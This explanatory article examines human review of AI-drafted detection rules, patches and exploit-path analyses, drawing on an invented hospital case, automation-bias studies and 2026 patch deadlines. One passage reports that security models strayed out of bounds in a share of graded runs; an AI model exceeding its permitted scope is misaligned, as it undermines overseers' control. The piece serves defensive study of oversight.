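# Human validation of AI-drafted detection rules, patches and exploit-path analyses before production use

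## What an AI cyber model drafts and where the drafts go

Security teams now use large language models for much of the written work of defence, including finding flaws in code, proposing fixes and writing queries that detect intruders. An AI cyber model is a general or specially trained AI model that does this work. Its output is a draft until a responsible person has approved it. Production means the live systems that an organisation and its users depend on. Validation is the step between draft and production, in which tests and human judgement provide evidence that the draft works as intended and does no harm.

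If a test attack fails against a patched program, that is evidence, but not proof, that the patch is sound. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points to a computer science result that no algorithm can decide the non-trivial properties of arbitrary programs. No tool, with or without AI, can therefore guarantee for every program that no route leads to an exploitable state. CSET concludes that people may still have to verify such patches.

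### An invented hospital and its three drafts

This example uses a fictional hospital and invented figures. Patients upload referral letters to the hospital's online appointment service, where a document converter maintained by the hospital's own developers turns them into a standard format. The converter has a flaw that lets it read a length from the uploaded file and copy that many bytes into memory without checking that they fit. The service produces 40 million events a day of telemetry, the recorded activity (processes, logins, network traffic, e-mails) that a security team can search. The hospital gives an AI cyber model the source code and a description of the network, and the model returns an exploit path, a detection rule and a patch.

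An exploit path is the sequence of steps by which an attacker could get from a starting position to a target. In this example, the attacker uploads a malformed letter to an internet-facing service, takes control of the converter, finds the appointment service's database password on that machine, and uses it to read the patient records. Each step is a claim about this hospital's network that could be false. For example, the converter's account might not be able to read the password, or the database might refuse logins from that machine. The first step depends on reachability, which is whether an attacker's input can get to the vulnerable code in the system as the hospital has deployed it. A proof of concept, an input or small program that triggers the flaw, can show that the flaw exists but cannot by itself show that the rest of the path is open.

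OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two flaws that the company's model GPT‑5.6‑Cyber found in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The first let an attacker read and overwrite memory inside a protective sandbox, and the second let the attacker escape it. OpenAI's researchers validated the findings before reporting them to Google, which fixed the first flaw (CVE-2026-15903).

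A detection rule is a query or pattern that raises an alert, or blocks an action, when recorded activity matches it. The model's draft for the hospital uses the style of Sigma, an open text format that other programs translate into the query language of a particular monitoring product:

```yaml
title: Document converter starts a command shell
logsource:
    category: process_creation
    product: linux
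detection:
    selection:
        ParentImage|endswith: '/docconvert'
        Image|endswith:
            - '/sh'
            - '/bash'
    condition: selection
level: high
```

The rule matches whenever the converter launches a command shell, the program a user or an intruder types commands into. A converter seldom has reason to do that, but the rule will also match a nightly maintenance job that starts a shell from the converter, and it will miss an attacker who never opens one.

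A patch is a change to software intended to remove a vulnerability. The hospital's is two lines long (a plus sign marks each added line):

```diff
 size_t n = read_length(file);
+if (n > sizeof(name))
+    return ERR_BAD_FILE;
 memcpy(name, file->data, n);
```

The converter now rejects a file whose stated length exceeds the space available. Reviewers have to determine whether this removes the cause of the flaw or only blocks one way of reaching it. Two kinds of test help. A regression test checks that existing functions still work after a change, for example that ordinary referral letters still convert. A developer's test, which the software's own developers added with their fix, records the behaviour they intended. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* uses "regression test" differently, for a test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards. Such a test shows that the flaw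 has gone, but not whether anything else has broken.

### Three routes into production

The drafts travel separately, and different people can stop them.

| Draft | Route | Points at which a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit path | List of findings, ranking, work order, engineer's time | Accepting or dismissing the finding; setting its rank; issuing the work order; closing it |
| Detection rule | Rule repository, monitoring system, alert queue, analyst | Merging the rule; switching it on; allowing it to block; withdrawing it |
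| Patch | Patch file, pull request, automated tests, merged code, release | Accepting the finding; reading the change; merging; releasing; halting the release |

An exploit-path analysis doesn't change any system directly, but it influences what people work on, even when nobody is required to follow it. OpenAI's Codex Security, a tool that scans code repositories for vulnerabilities, can check a team's existing alerts and tickets against the current code. According to OpenAI, the tool traces the relevant inputs and code paths, looks for controls already in place, and reports whether the evidence supports action, suggests that the issue does not apply, or calls for further review. Dismissals need the closest attention, because an engineer will eventually look at a finding the tool promotes but may never see one it dismisses. The hospital therefore needs someone with the authority and time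 to reopen dismissals.

The detection rule enters a repository, a store of text files with a history of every change, where a colleague reviews it before it goes to the monitoring system. Once live, the rule sends alerts to a queue for analysts. Allowing it to block activity as well is a separate decision, because a false alarm from a blocking rule could stop patients' letters from converting. One model may draft the rule and another may rank the alerts it produces by urgency. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists ranking and routing alerts among the uses of advanced models, but says that alerts would still go to a security team and that people would still make the important decisions.

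Patches follow the most formal route because software teams were reviewing each other's changes long before language models. In Codex Security, an engineer opens a finding that the team has accepted and asks for a patch. The tool tries to reproduce the problem where feasible and writes the patch to a separate file, so the engineer's working copy stays unchanged. The engineer then reads every changed file, applies the patch and verifies the result. OpenAI tells reviewers to reject broad restructuring, unrelated tidying, and changes that weaken another security control. The patch then goes into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues examine before it joins the main code, and is finally released. A staged release puts the change on a few systems first and widens only if nothing goes wrong. If the hospital cannot wait that long, it can lower its exposure with a temporary mitigation,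 such as switching off uploads, until the patch is ready.

When the flaw is in someone else's software, the maintainer of that software also has to accept the patch. OpenAI's *Daybreak* gives counts for Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits that pairs models with expert reviewers. Across 65 open-source projects, it had found 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458 (69%). Some of the other 203 may still be awaiting a decision. Experts had already been involved in developing and testing these patches, so the acceptance rate is a poor guide to what a hospital would get straight from a model.

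Maintainers will also have less time to decide. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's deadline for disclosing flaws it has reported. For reports made on or after 1 January 2027, the deadline falls from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic argues that flaws no longer stay private for months, because when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company will still send a patch or mitigation with each report where possible. The new deadlines apply to AI-discovered findings only if a human has reviewed them, so they do not cover the unreviewed findings that Anthropic's OSS Scanner service sends directly to open-source maintainers.

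### Counting right and wrong alerts

A false positive is a benign event that a rule flags as an attack, or a reported vulnerability that turns out not to be one. Two ratios summarise how a rule performs. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real attacks; recall is the share of real attacks that raise an alert. Suppose the hospital's security team stages ten harmless mock attacks in one day, each leaving a single event in the telemetry, and then counts them as real attacks for the test:

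| | Rule raises an alert | Rule stays silent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign event | 32 | 39,999,958 | 39,999,990 |
| Total | 40 | 39,999,960 | 40,000,000 |

Precision is 8 out of 40, or 20%. Recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The rule classified more than 99.9999% of the day's 40 million events correctly, but that number is useless because attacks are so rare that almost any rule would look accurate, and a rule that never fired would score even higher.

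OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a review of 27 software projects by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions. Software maintainers assessed 88 potential issues that several companies' models had raised, and confirmed 95% of them as genuine. This precision is high, but it covers only the issues that maintainers assessed. The models' recall is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws they missed.

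### What the makers offer and what they leave to people

OpenAI sells its defensive tools under the name Daybreak. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak uses Codex Security to identify risky attack paths* describes an earlier arrangement with three levels of access to GPT‑5.5 models. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models, including GPT‑5.6 Sol, without the filters that would block some legitimate security requests. OpenAI recommends that most approved defenders start with Blue. Red gives access to models OpenAI trained specifically for vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing. The hospital's three drafts all fall within Blue, which covers detection engineering, vulnerability triage and patch validation.

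The specially trained model, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, complies with more advanced requests than GPT‑5.6 Sol, but its drafts are not always better. On OpenAI's internal test of such requests, which include building exploit chains and bypassing authentication, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed 95.0%, against 2.0% for GPT‑5.6 Sol with Blue access. That test measures how often a model complies, not whether its answers are correct. On a second internal test, which scored models on finding serious flaws, building a working proof of concept and writing a good report, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber did worse than GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI believes this is because it sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports. Such reports give a human reviewer less to check.

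On 5 November 2026 OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding exploitable vulnerabilities and developing fixes. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes it as a version of GPT‑6 Astra that OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity under its own risk framework. Only selected Daybreak Red customers had access at first. *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* (International Business Times) reports that OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. It also reports that the model strayed out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs without special safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, but cautions that independent verification is limited so far. The discovery of the 81 Firefox flaws is better supported than the other results because Mozilla itself classified the flaws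 as high severity and has released fixes for many of them.

Codex Security does not apply patches automatically; a user reviews the proposed patch and submits it as a pull request. OpenAI advises customers to put these requests through their normal review and recommends a further check by its own code-review tool, to catch fixes that break something else. That tool is also a model, so the hospital should not count its check as human review. OpenAI also says people should "independently verify deployed fixes". Its advice for ChatGPT, which can draft a detection rule from a log excerpt or an incident timeline, is looser: the user must check the underlying evidence and decide what to do. Scans that run on a user's own machine, however, have that user's permissions and do not pause for approval, so the hospital has to remove unrelated passwords and keys before it starts one.

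Anthropic made its clearest promise of human review in February 2026, for a limited preview of Claude Code Security. Help Net Security's *Claude Code scans, verifies, and patches code vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "Nothing is applied without human approval". By October, a service named Claude Security was in public beta for business customers. It suggests patches for review and uses all of Anthropic's models, including Claude Mythos. Customers do not need admission to the Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for safeguards adjusted to defensive work. A separate programme, Glasswing, gives vetted users capabilities that Anthropic's public models might block.

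Help Net Security's *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (2026) explains that the service ranks its findings using a threat model, which describes what a system has to protect and from whom. The service generates this model, and the customer's team can review and edit it. The service then rates each finding against the model and explains how an attacker could reach the vulnerable code, sometimes with a diagram of the attack path. An error in the threat model therefore affects every later ranking. If the hospital's threat model wrongly records that only staff can upload letters, the service may rank the converter flaw too low and give a well-argued explanation for doing so.

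Google has used AI for security work since at least 2024, when one of its research teams used an AI agent to find a previously unknown flaw in the SQLite database engine, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The company now competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for security customers.

The makers' commitments are firmer for code changes than for findings. Help Net Security reports that Claude Security marks a finding as fixed when a patch lands and reopens it if the problem reappears, and that an engineer can also mark a finding as resolved in the same session in which Claude helped fix it. A hospital that wants a second person to confirm the repair has to add that step to its own procedure. CERT Polska, the Polish computer emergency team, checked repairs by hand. Its researchers used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, tested the findings on real systems,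 and later confirmed that the fixes MikroTik released stopped the attacks they had observed.

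## How advice that nobody is bound to follow shapes decisions

Most security teams treat what their AI tools produce as advice. In the industry survey reported in *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 80% of respondents said that their AI tools for managing vulnerabilities make recommendations that still need human review. Only 6% had automated decisions with minimal oversight. SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* also reports that 50% of organisations hold the human decision-maker accountable when a flawed AI recommendation leads to a catastrophic incident or an outage. Although a person makes the final decision, the model has often already determined what that person reads first and what they never see.

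### From the first explanation to the closed ticket

People tend to stay close to the first answer they get, which psychologists call anchoring. In security work, that answer is often an account of what happened. Huntress' *The Real Reason You Won't Hand the Work to AI* describes the security company's search for a way to detect attackers who take over accounts with stolen Microsoft 365 sessions. The model picked an application identifier from an attacker's activity and labelled it distinctive enough for a new rule. The identifier was rare in that organisation, but it belonged to the ordinary Outlook desktop client, which appears in legitimate activity at more than 17% of the company's customers. An engineer who accepted the explanation would have spent the afternoon refining a rule for the wrong identifier. The same query, run across all customers, found another identifier, which appeared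 at only three organisations and was used only to rewrite inbox rules.

Ranking matters most when there is more work than people can do. According to Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, enterprises face upwards of 3,000 alerts a day, and in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated. If a model orders such a queue, an alert placed near the bottom is in effect dismissed, although nobody decided to dismiss it. The order can also be wrong. *Structured but Fragile* (2026), a study of language models in security decisions, warns that models may rank widely recognised controls above those that best suit the particular system, and that their evaluations shift with wording and with the size of the problem. At the hospital, a model might rank two-step login for staff above removing the database password from the converter's machine. Two-step login is sound general advice,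 but it would not stop an attacker who comes in through an uploaded letter.

An omission is harder to notice than a bad ranking because there is nothing to look at. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, gave Copilot's review feature code samples with known vulnerabilities. It frequently missed serious ones, including SQL injection (input that a database executes as a command) and cross-site scripting (input that runs as code in another user's browser). Most of its comments were about minor problems such as style and typing errors. A developer who receives ten such comments can see that the tool has reviewed the file, and may conclude that the file contains nothing worse. Likewise, if an intruder at the hospital evades the detection rule by avoiding the command shell, the analysts' queue looks the same as it would with no intruder.

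Approving a finished draft is also easier than replacing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as AI-generated. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The hospital's developers face this choice with the two-line patch. If some genuine referral letters have fields too long for the space available, a better repair would reserve more space instead of rejecting those letters. But someone would have to write and test that repair, while the draft already stops the overflow and is ready to merge.

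Once the patch is merged, someone closes the ticket, and the search usually ends because no open item gives anyone a reason to continue. The converter may still have a second function that copies the same field without a check. Some tools close items without waiting for a person. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft product that sorts suspicious emails reported by users and resolves the ones it classifies as harmless, so that analysts do not spend time on them.

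### From alert to automatic block

A rule that only raises alerts can do limited damage, and colleagues may review it with that in mind. At the hospital, the maintenance job would set off the shell rule every night, and an analyst would soon learn to close the false alarm. Months later, an engineer might connect every alert marked "high" to a response that stops the process and cuts the machine off from the network. The nightly false alarm would then take the converter out of service. Because the engineer made the change in another product's settings, the rule's text would stay the same and its repository would contain no new version for anyone to review.

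Splunk's *When Should You Trust AI For Mission-Critical Tasks in the SOC?* gives a larger hypothetical example, in which a model classifies some activity as abnormal and automatically blocks all authentication, halting work across the organisation. American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026) describes milder, real failures, reported in a conference talk by Ankit Gupta of the auto lender Exeter Finance and Shilpi Mittal of Tyson Foods. They had built an assistant to summarise alerts and gather context, and found that giving the model too much autonomy broke production environments.

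### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which examines whether language models defer too much to other security tools, also summarises the research on people and distinguishes two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as an engineer would by deploying the rule that matches Outlook. An error of omission is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as a developer might after reading Copilot's comments about typing errors.

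The two can be hard to separate in an alert queue. A verdict of "not malicious" is advice, but an analyst who follows it when it is wrong does nothing and misses an attack. People can also rely on a tool too little, which human-factors researchers call disuse. False alarms often cause it.

### An experiment with 167 analysts

Few experiments have measured these errors in security professionals. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports little empirical research on how trust signals, such as a displayed confidence score, affect analysts' decisions. Bono's randomised trial of the phishing agent is the most useful here because it separates right advice, wrong advice and no advice, although Microsoft was testing its own product.

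Bono recruited 167 external security analysts and gave each a queue of 25 real emails to classify as malicious or not. Pay depended on speed and accuracy. A control group of 52 worked without an AI agent. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short rationale. The remaining 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with the flagged ones first, but saw no verdicts and no mention of AI.

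The agent had classified all 93 emails in the source collection correctly, so Bono had to add errors. Every queue contained one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. Each false "not malicious" verdict came with a plausible rationale adapted to the email. Bono also told the advised group that the agent was right in about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of the others.

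The percentages in the top four rows below come from the trial. Multiplying them by the number of emails of each kind gives the expected number of correct answers in a queue of 25.

| Email and verdict | Emails | Right without advice | Right with advice | Expected right, without | Expected right, with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 4 | 82% | 88% | 3.28 | 3.52 |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 19 | 65% | 86% | 12.35 | 16.34 |
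| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 1 | 52% | 46% | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 1 | 83% | 54% | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Whole queue | 25 | 68% | 83% | 16.98 | 20.86 |

Average accuracy rises by 15 percentage points, but analysts' error rate on malicious emails that the agent wrongly cleared rises from 17% to 46%. A manager who saw only the average would miss this increase, because such emails make up 4% of the queue.

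Wrongly flagging an email did much less harm than wrongly clearing one. The error rate on wrongly flagged emails rose from 48% to 54%, which could easily be due to chance. Advised analysts scrutinized the agent's clearances less than its malicious verdicts. They spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group did, and Bono concludes that they were not rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts.

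The gain in the average also comes almost entirely from harmless mail. By the same arithmetic, expected false alarms fall from 7.1 to 3.2 per queue, while expected misses stay at about 0.9 of the five malicious emails. The advice therefore prevented much wasted work, but it concentrated the misses among emails that the agent had cleared. An attacker who learned which kinds of email the agent clears could send more of them.

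Ranking accounted for most of the time saved. When Bono counted only the emails that the agent had flagged, advised analysts found 3.1 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, depending on the agent's assumed accuracy and the share of malicious mail. The group that saw no verdicts had much of the same gain, so Bono attributes about 83% of the gain to leaving out the cleared emails and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

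Bono argues from this that the agent should go on closing cleared emails unread, since analysts mostly agree with its clearances anyway. This treats automation bias as a reason for more automation, and the argument is weaker than it looks. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails, analysts who read only the flagged ones will catch about 70% of the total (88% of 80%). Reading the cleared emails as well would add another 11 percentage points (54% of the remaining 20%), even with the bias that the trial measured, but analysts would have to read 20 more emails in every queue of 25. Bono found no statistically significant loss of recall against the control group, which caught 79%. If the agent were as accurate as it was on the original 93 emails, the extra reading would find nothing. Whether to close items automatically therefore depends on how many attacks the agent misses, which analysts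 cannot find out if they no longer read the emails it clears.

Other security experiments are smaller and mostly involve people who don't do the work professionally. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), 24 people with a computer science background, none of them professional analysts, looked for intrusions in network traffic. They found 59% of the attacks alone and 75% with a GPT‑4 assistant, although the assistant found only half of them by itself. But each person judged just two samples in each condition and always worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

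Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a study of master's students in which the benefit of using a language model depended on the difficulty of the task. Students who used one were better at spotting phishing and ranking passwords by strength. When matching defences to complex threats, such as attacks on flaws that have no patch yet, they sometimes followed the model's incorrect suggestions, and their answers became less reliable.

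### Reviewers of code and patches

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested anchoring by asking 29 experienced developers to review 12 small programs containing a total of 48 planted defects. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by ChatGPT (then based on GPT‑4), and some from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted defect.

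| Starting point | Planted defects in the supplied review | Planted defects in the final review |
|---|---:|---:|
| No supplied review | None | 50% (median) |
| ChatGPT's review | 42% (mean) | 50% (median) |
| Complete review | 100% | Usually 100% |

Reviewers who started with ChatGPT's list, which included 42% of the planted defects, ended up reporting about as many of them as reviewers who started without a list. They kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised but added few planted defects to those it had found. Their comments tended to stay on the lines it had pointed out. Across all reviews of each kind, developers working alone commented on 484 different lines, and those with ChatGPT's review commented on 371. ChatGPT's reviews led developers to report more low-severity issues but saved no time. Most of the planted defects concerned code quality rather than security, and GPT‑4 is now an old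 model. A newer model would probably find more, and the result with the complete review suggests that developers would benefit, but it gives no reason to expect them to look harder for what the newer model misses.

With patches, the trouble comes from suggestions that appear to work. In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024) gave 40 student developers real defects to fix in open-source Java projects. In some sessions the students had only the project's tests. In others they also had a suggested change that passed every test. The change was either correct or deceptive, meaning that it left the defect partly unrepaired, and the students did not know which.

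Of the students given a correct suggestion, 93.3% repaired the defect, but 67.5% of those given a deceptive one submitted a patch that passed the tests and was still wrong. Compared with having only the tests, deceptive suggestions from repair tools cut the odds of success by 65%, while correct ones raised them by 14,000%. Programming experience gave no detectable protection. The repair tools predated today's language models, but the students were in much the same position as the hospital's developers when they have a patch that has passed its tests.

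There is even less direct evidence on vulnerability patches. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which 60 freelance developers will repair vulnerable programs with and without a language model. The researchers will use hidden security tests to detect what they call fake fixes, patches that pass the visible tests without removing the root cause. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, two of the 16 submissions written without a model were fake fixes, and none of the 16 written with one were. This result runs against the researchers' hypothesis, but the pilot is far too small to settle the question.

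For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them work with AI assistants. The engineers trusted security-critical code about as much as routine boilerplate. If that is common, a team cannot rely on its reviewers to take more care unprompted when a draft touches a login check or a password store.

None of these security studies recorded what experts thought before they saw the machine's answer, so it is hard to tell who changed their mind. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, did record this. Medical experts estimated whether the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side 67 times and otherwise kept their first judgement or already agreed with the AI. Of the switches, 29 corrected a mistake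 and 38, about 7% of all assessments, overturned a correct judgement. Time pressure did not change how often experts abandoned a correct judgement, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

### When people ignore good advice

People can rely too heavily on advice, but they also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy with members of the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice from an AI system significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice, which they did at rates of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Given those figures, a security team might do better to worry about analysts who ignore a sound warning. However, the experiment covered only errors of commission. Bono's analysts also resisted false accusations fairly well, but their accuracy collapsed on false reassurance,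 which the military study did not test.

A correct suggestion also failed to help developers in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (Cambronero, Shen and colleagues, 2019). The developers received the faulty line of a C program and five candidate patches, one of which was correct, but they produced no more correct repairs than a group without the patches and were no faster. Eladawy and colleagues' students did very well with a single correct suggestion, so having to find the right patch among four wrong ones may explain part of the difference.

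Reviewers may also be warier of AI-written code than discussions of automation bias imply. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed Python code. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers scanned the labelled passages as finely as the rest, which suggests they were equally thorough, and spent more time looking at them, up to 60% more for complex code.

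Khojah and colleagues did not measure whether the extra time helped participants find more faults. An older comparison of repair tools with manual repair, *Program Repair* (2022), gives some reason to doubt that it did. Its participants spent longer on incorrect patches than on correct ones, but the incorrect patches still misled them easily.

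## Deciding how much checking a draft needs

A detection rule that only raises alerts does not need the same scrutiny as a patch for a service that patients use every day. Reviewers' time is limited, so a team should sort its drafts before anyone reviews them. The person who sorts does not ask whether a draft is right. They assume that it is wrong, imagine it in production, and answer five questions:

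1. What would it break? A faulty alert wastes an analyst's time. A faulty converter patch stops referral letters, and a faulty change to an infusion pump could injure someone. If the draft dismisses a finding, the damage is whatever an attacker could do through the flaw that nobody fixes.
2. Can the team undo it? An analyst can switch off a rule in a minute, but nobody can restore records that a bad patch has corrupted since the last backup.
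3. How many systems does it touch? In July 2024 a faulty update to the detection content of CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. On one computer the same error would have been a nuisance.
4. Does it act or only alert? A rule that blocks activity can stop a service before anyone has looked at the alert.
5. How soon are attackers likely to strike? An internet-facing flaw that attackers already use leaves much less time than one on an isolated machine.

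How much checking a draft needs depends on the harm it could cause, how reversible its effects are, how widely they reach and what power it has to act. The likely timing of an attack determines how quickly the team must finish checking and whether it needs a temporary mitigation in the meantime. Urgency should not lower the standard of checking, because teams would then do the least testing on patches for the most dangerous flaws.

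Many scoring systems measure only urgency. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) gives a sample formula from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, that combines three scores out of 100: the flaw's technical severity (weighted 0.2), the exposure and sensitivity of the affected system (0.4), and the threat from attackers (0.4). Suppose the hospital's converter flaw scores 98 for severity, 100 for exposure because the service faces the internet and holds patients' data, and 75 for threat because a proof of concept exists. The total is 0.2 × 98 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 75 = 89.6. The same flaw on an internal machine with no sensitive data would score 59.6. These totals help the hospital decide which flaw to fix first, but they don't take the patch into account, so a two-line repair and a rewrite of the whole converter would score the same.

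The sorter should take the facts from the live configuration and the system inventory, not from the model's summary. Czarniak warns that a model with access to internal documents may retrieve an outdated network diagram and confidently describe a secure path that no longer exists. If nobody knows how many systems use a component, the draft stays in the stricter category until someone finds out. The number of changed lines is a poor guide, since a single line can disable a login check.

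A draft also needs sorting again when its use changes, for example when an engineer connects the hospital's shell rule to an automatic response. Czarniak recommends using AI tools to help with triage and suggest policies, but keeping automatic containment within workflows the team has already tested.

### How soon attackers strike

Recent estimates of the time from disclosure to exploitation differ by almost three months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the mean time to exploit at −7 days, based on Mandiant's work on 2025 incidents, so attackers were often using flaws before a patch existed. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication of the CVE entry, the public record that gives a vulnerability its number, to the first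 known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

A breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows how widely the times vary:

| First known exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23.4% |
| 1–31 days after | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32–365 days after | 156 | 31.5% |
| More than a year after | 148 | 29.9% |

With a spread like this, the mean and the median can be far apart. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) gives an example from Householder and colleagues, who found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 vulnerabilities. The median time until that code appeared was 2 days, but the mean was 91. A few long, secret campaigns before disclosure can instead pull the mean below zero, even if attackers reach most flaws only after publication. In an older study by Bilge and Dumitras, attackers had used 18 flaws for an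 average of 312 days before disclosure.

The negative mean is therefore a weak reason to rush a patch through review. If attackers used the flaw a week before the patch existed, even an instant review could not have prevented the first attacks. The figure is a better reason to use temporary mitigations and to look for signs of an intruder when installing the patch.

A team with a patch in hand is mainly concerned with the risk over the next few days, and disclosure raises that risk. Bilge and Dumitras found that attack volumes grew by up to five orders of magnitude after the flaws they studied became public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that disclosing a flaw and releasing a patch both increased attacks in the short run. As soon as an open-source maintainer's fix appears in the repository, anyone who reads it can find the flaw. The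 hospital wrote its own converter and can repair it without telling anyone, so it may have longer to check the patch.

These times also cover only the flaws that attackers exploited. Garrity divides the number of newly exploited flaws by the number of newly published ones and gets 1.4% for the first half of 2026, compared with a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws found with AI assistance. These shares may rise, because evidence of exploitation often surfaces months or years late. But the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication has stayed at about 200 per half-year since 2024, while the number published has grown sharply. So far, AI-discovered flaws have given defenders many more patches to check without a matching rise in early attacks.

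### Patch deadlines that changed in 2026

Governments have nevertheless shortened their deadlines. On 10 June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which updates and combines two earlier directives for federal civilian agencies. Federal deadlines had averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). The shortest deadline is now three days.

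An agency has to establish four facts: whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw (CISA keeps a catalogue), whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, and whether success gives them total control. The CERT Coordination Center sets out all 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*. They reduce to these rows:

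| Facts that hold | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days; also a forensic check if the flaw is in the catalogue and gives total control |
| Any two | 14 days, or 60 if the two are automation and total control |
| Only known exploitation | 14 days |
| Only public exposure, or only automation | 60 days |
| Only total control, or none | Next scheduled major upgrade |

If the hospital were a federal agency, its converter flaw would fall in the top row. The flaw is not in the catalogue, but the service is public, an attacker could automate the uploads, and a successful attack would give the attacker control of the converter.

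CISA found that only 1% of one large agency's vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days, while about 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The three-day limit will still be hard to meet. CISA officials cited Verizon's figures for 2025, when organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the catalogue and took a median of 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can keep to three days. CISA's Chris Butera told Federal News Network that CISA chose three days over 24 hours because it believes agencies can meet that limit.

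Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the timelines. The law firm Wiley calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), and notes that the guidance does not cover flaws without a patch or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. VulnCheck runs vulnerable computers as decoys, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 of the newly exploited flaws against these decoys. CISA's catalogue included only 12 of the 61, according to Garrity.

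The directive also focuses on the edge of the network. CISA says this is because intruders already inside mostly rely on valid passwords and weak configurations (Help Net Security, *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”*, 2026). The hospital's exploit path includes such a step, because the converter's machine stores the password to the patient database. That password has no CVE number and no deadline, and the attacker could use it after getting in through any other flaw on the same machine.

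India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, went further on 25 May 2026. Its guidance gives organisations an indicative 12 hours to contain or fix actively exploited flaws in internet-facing systems, as Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws* reports. Other critical flaws in exposed systems get one day. According to Mondaq, no statutory rule-making power backs these timelines.

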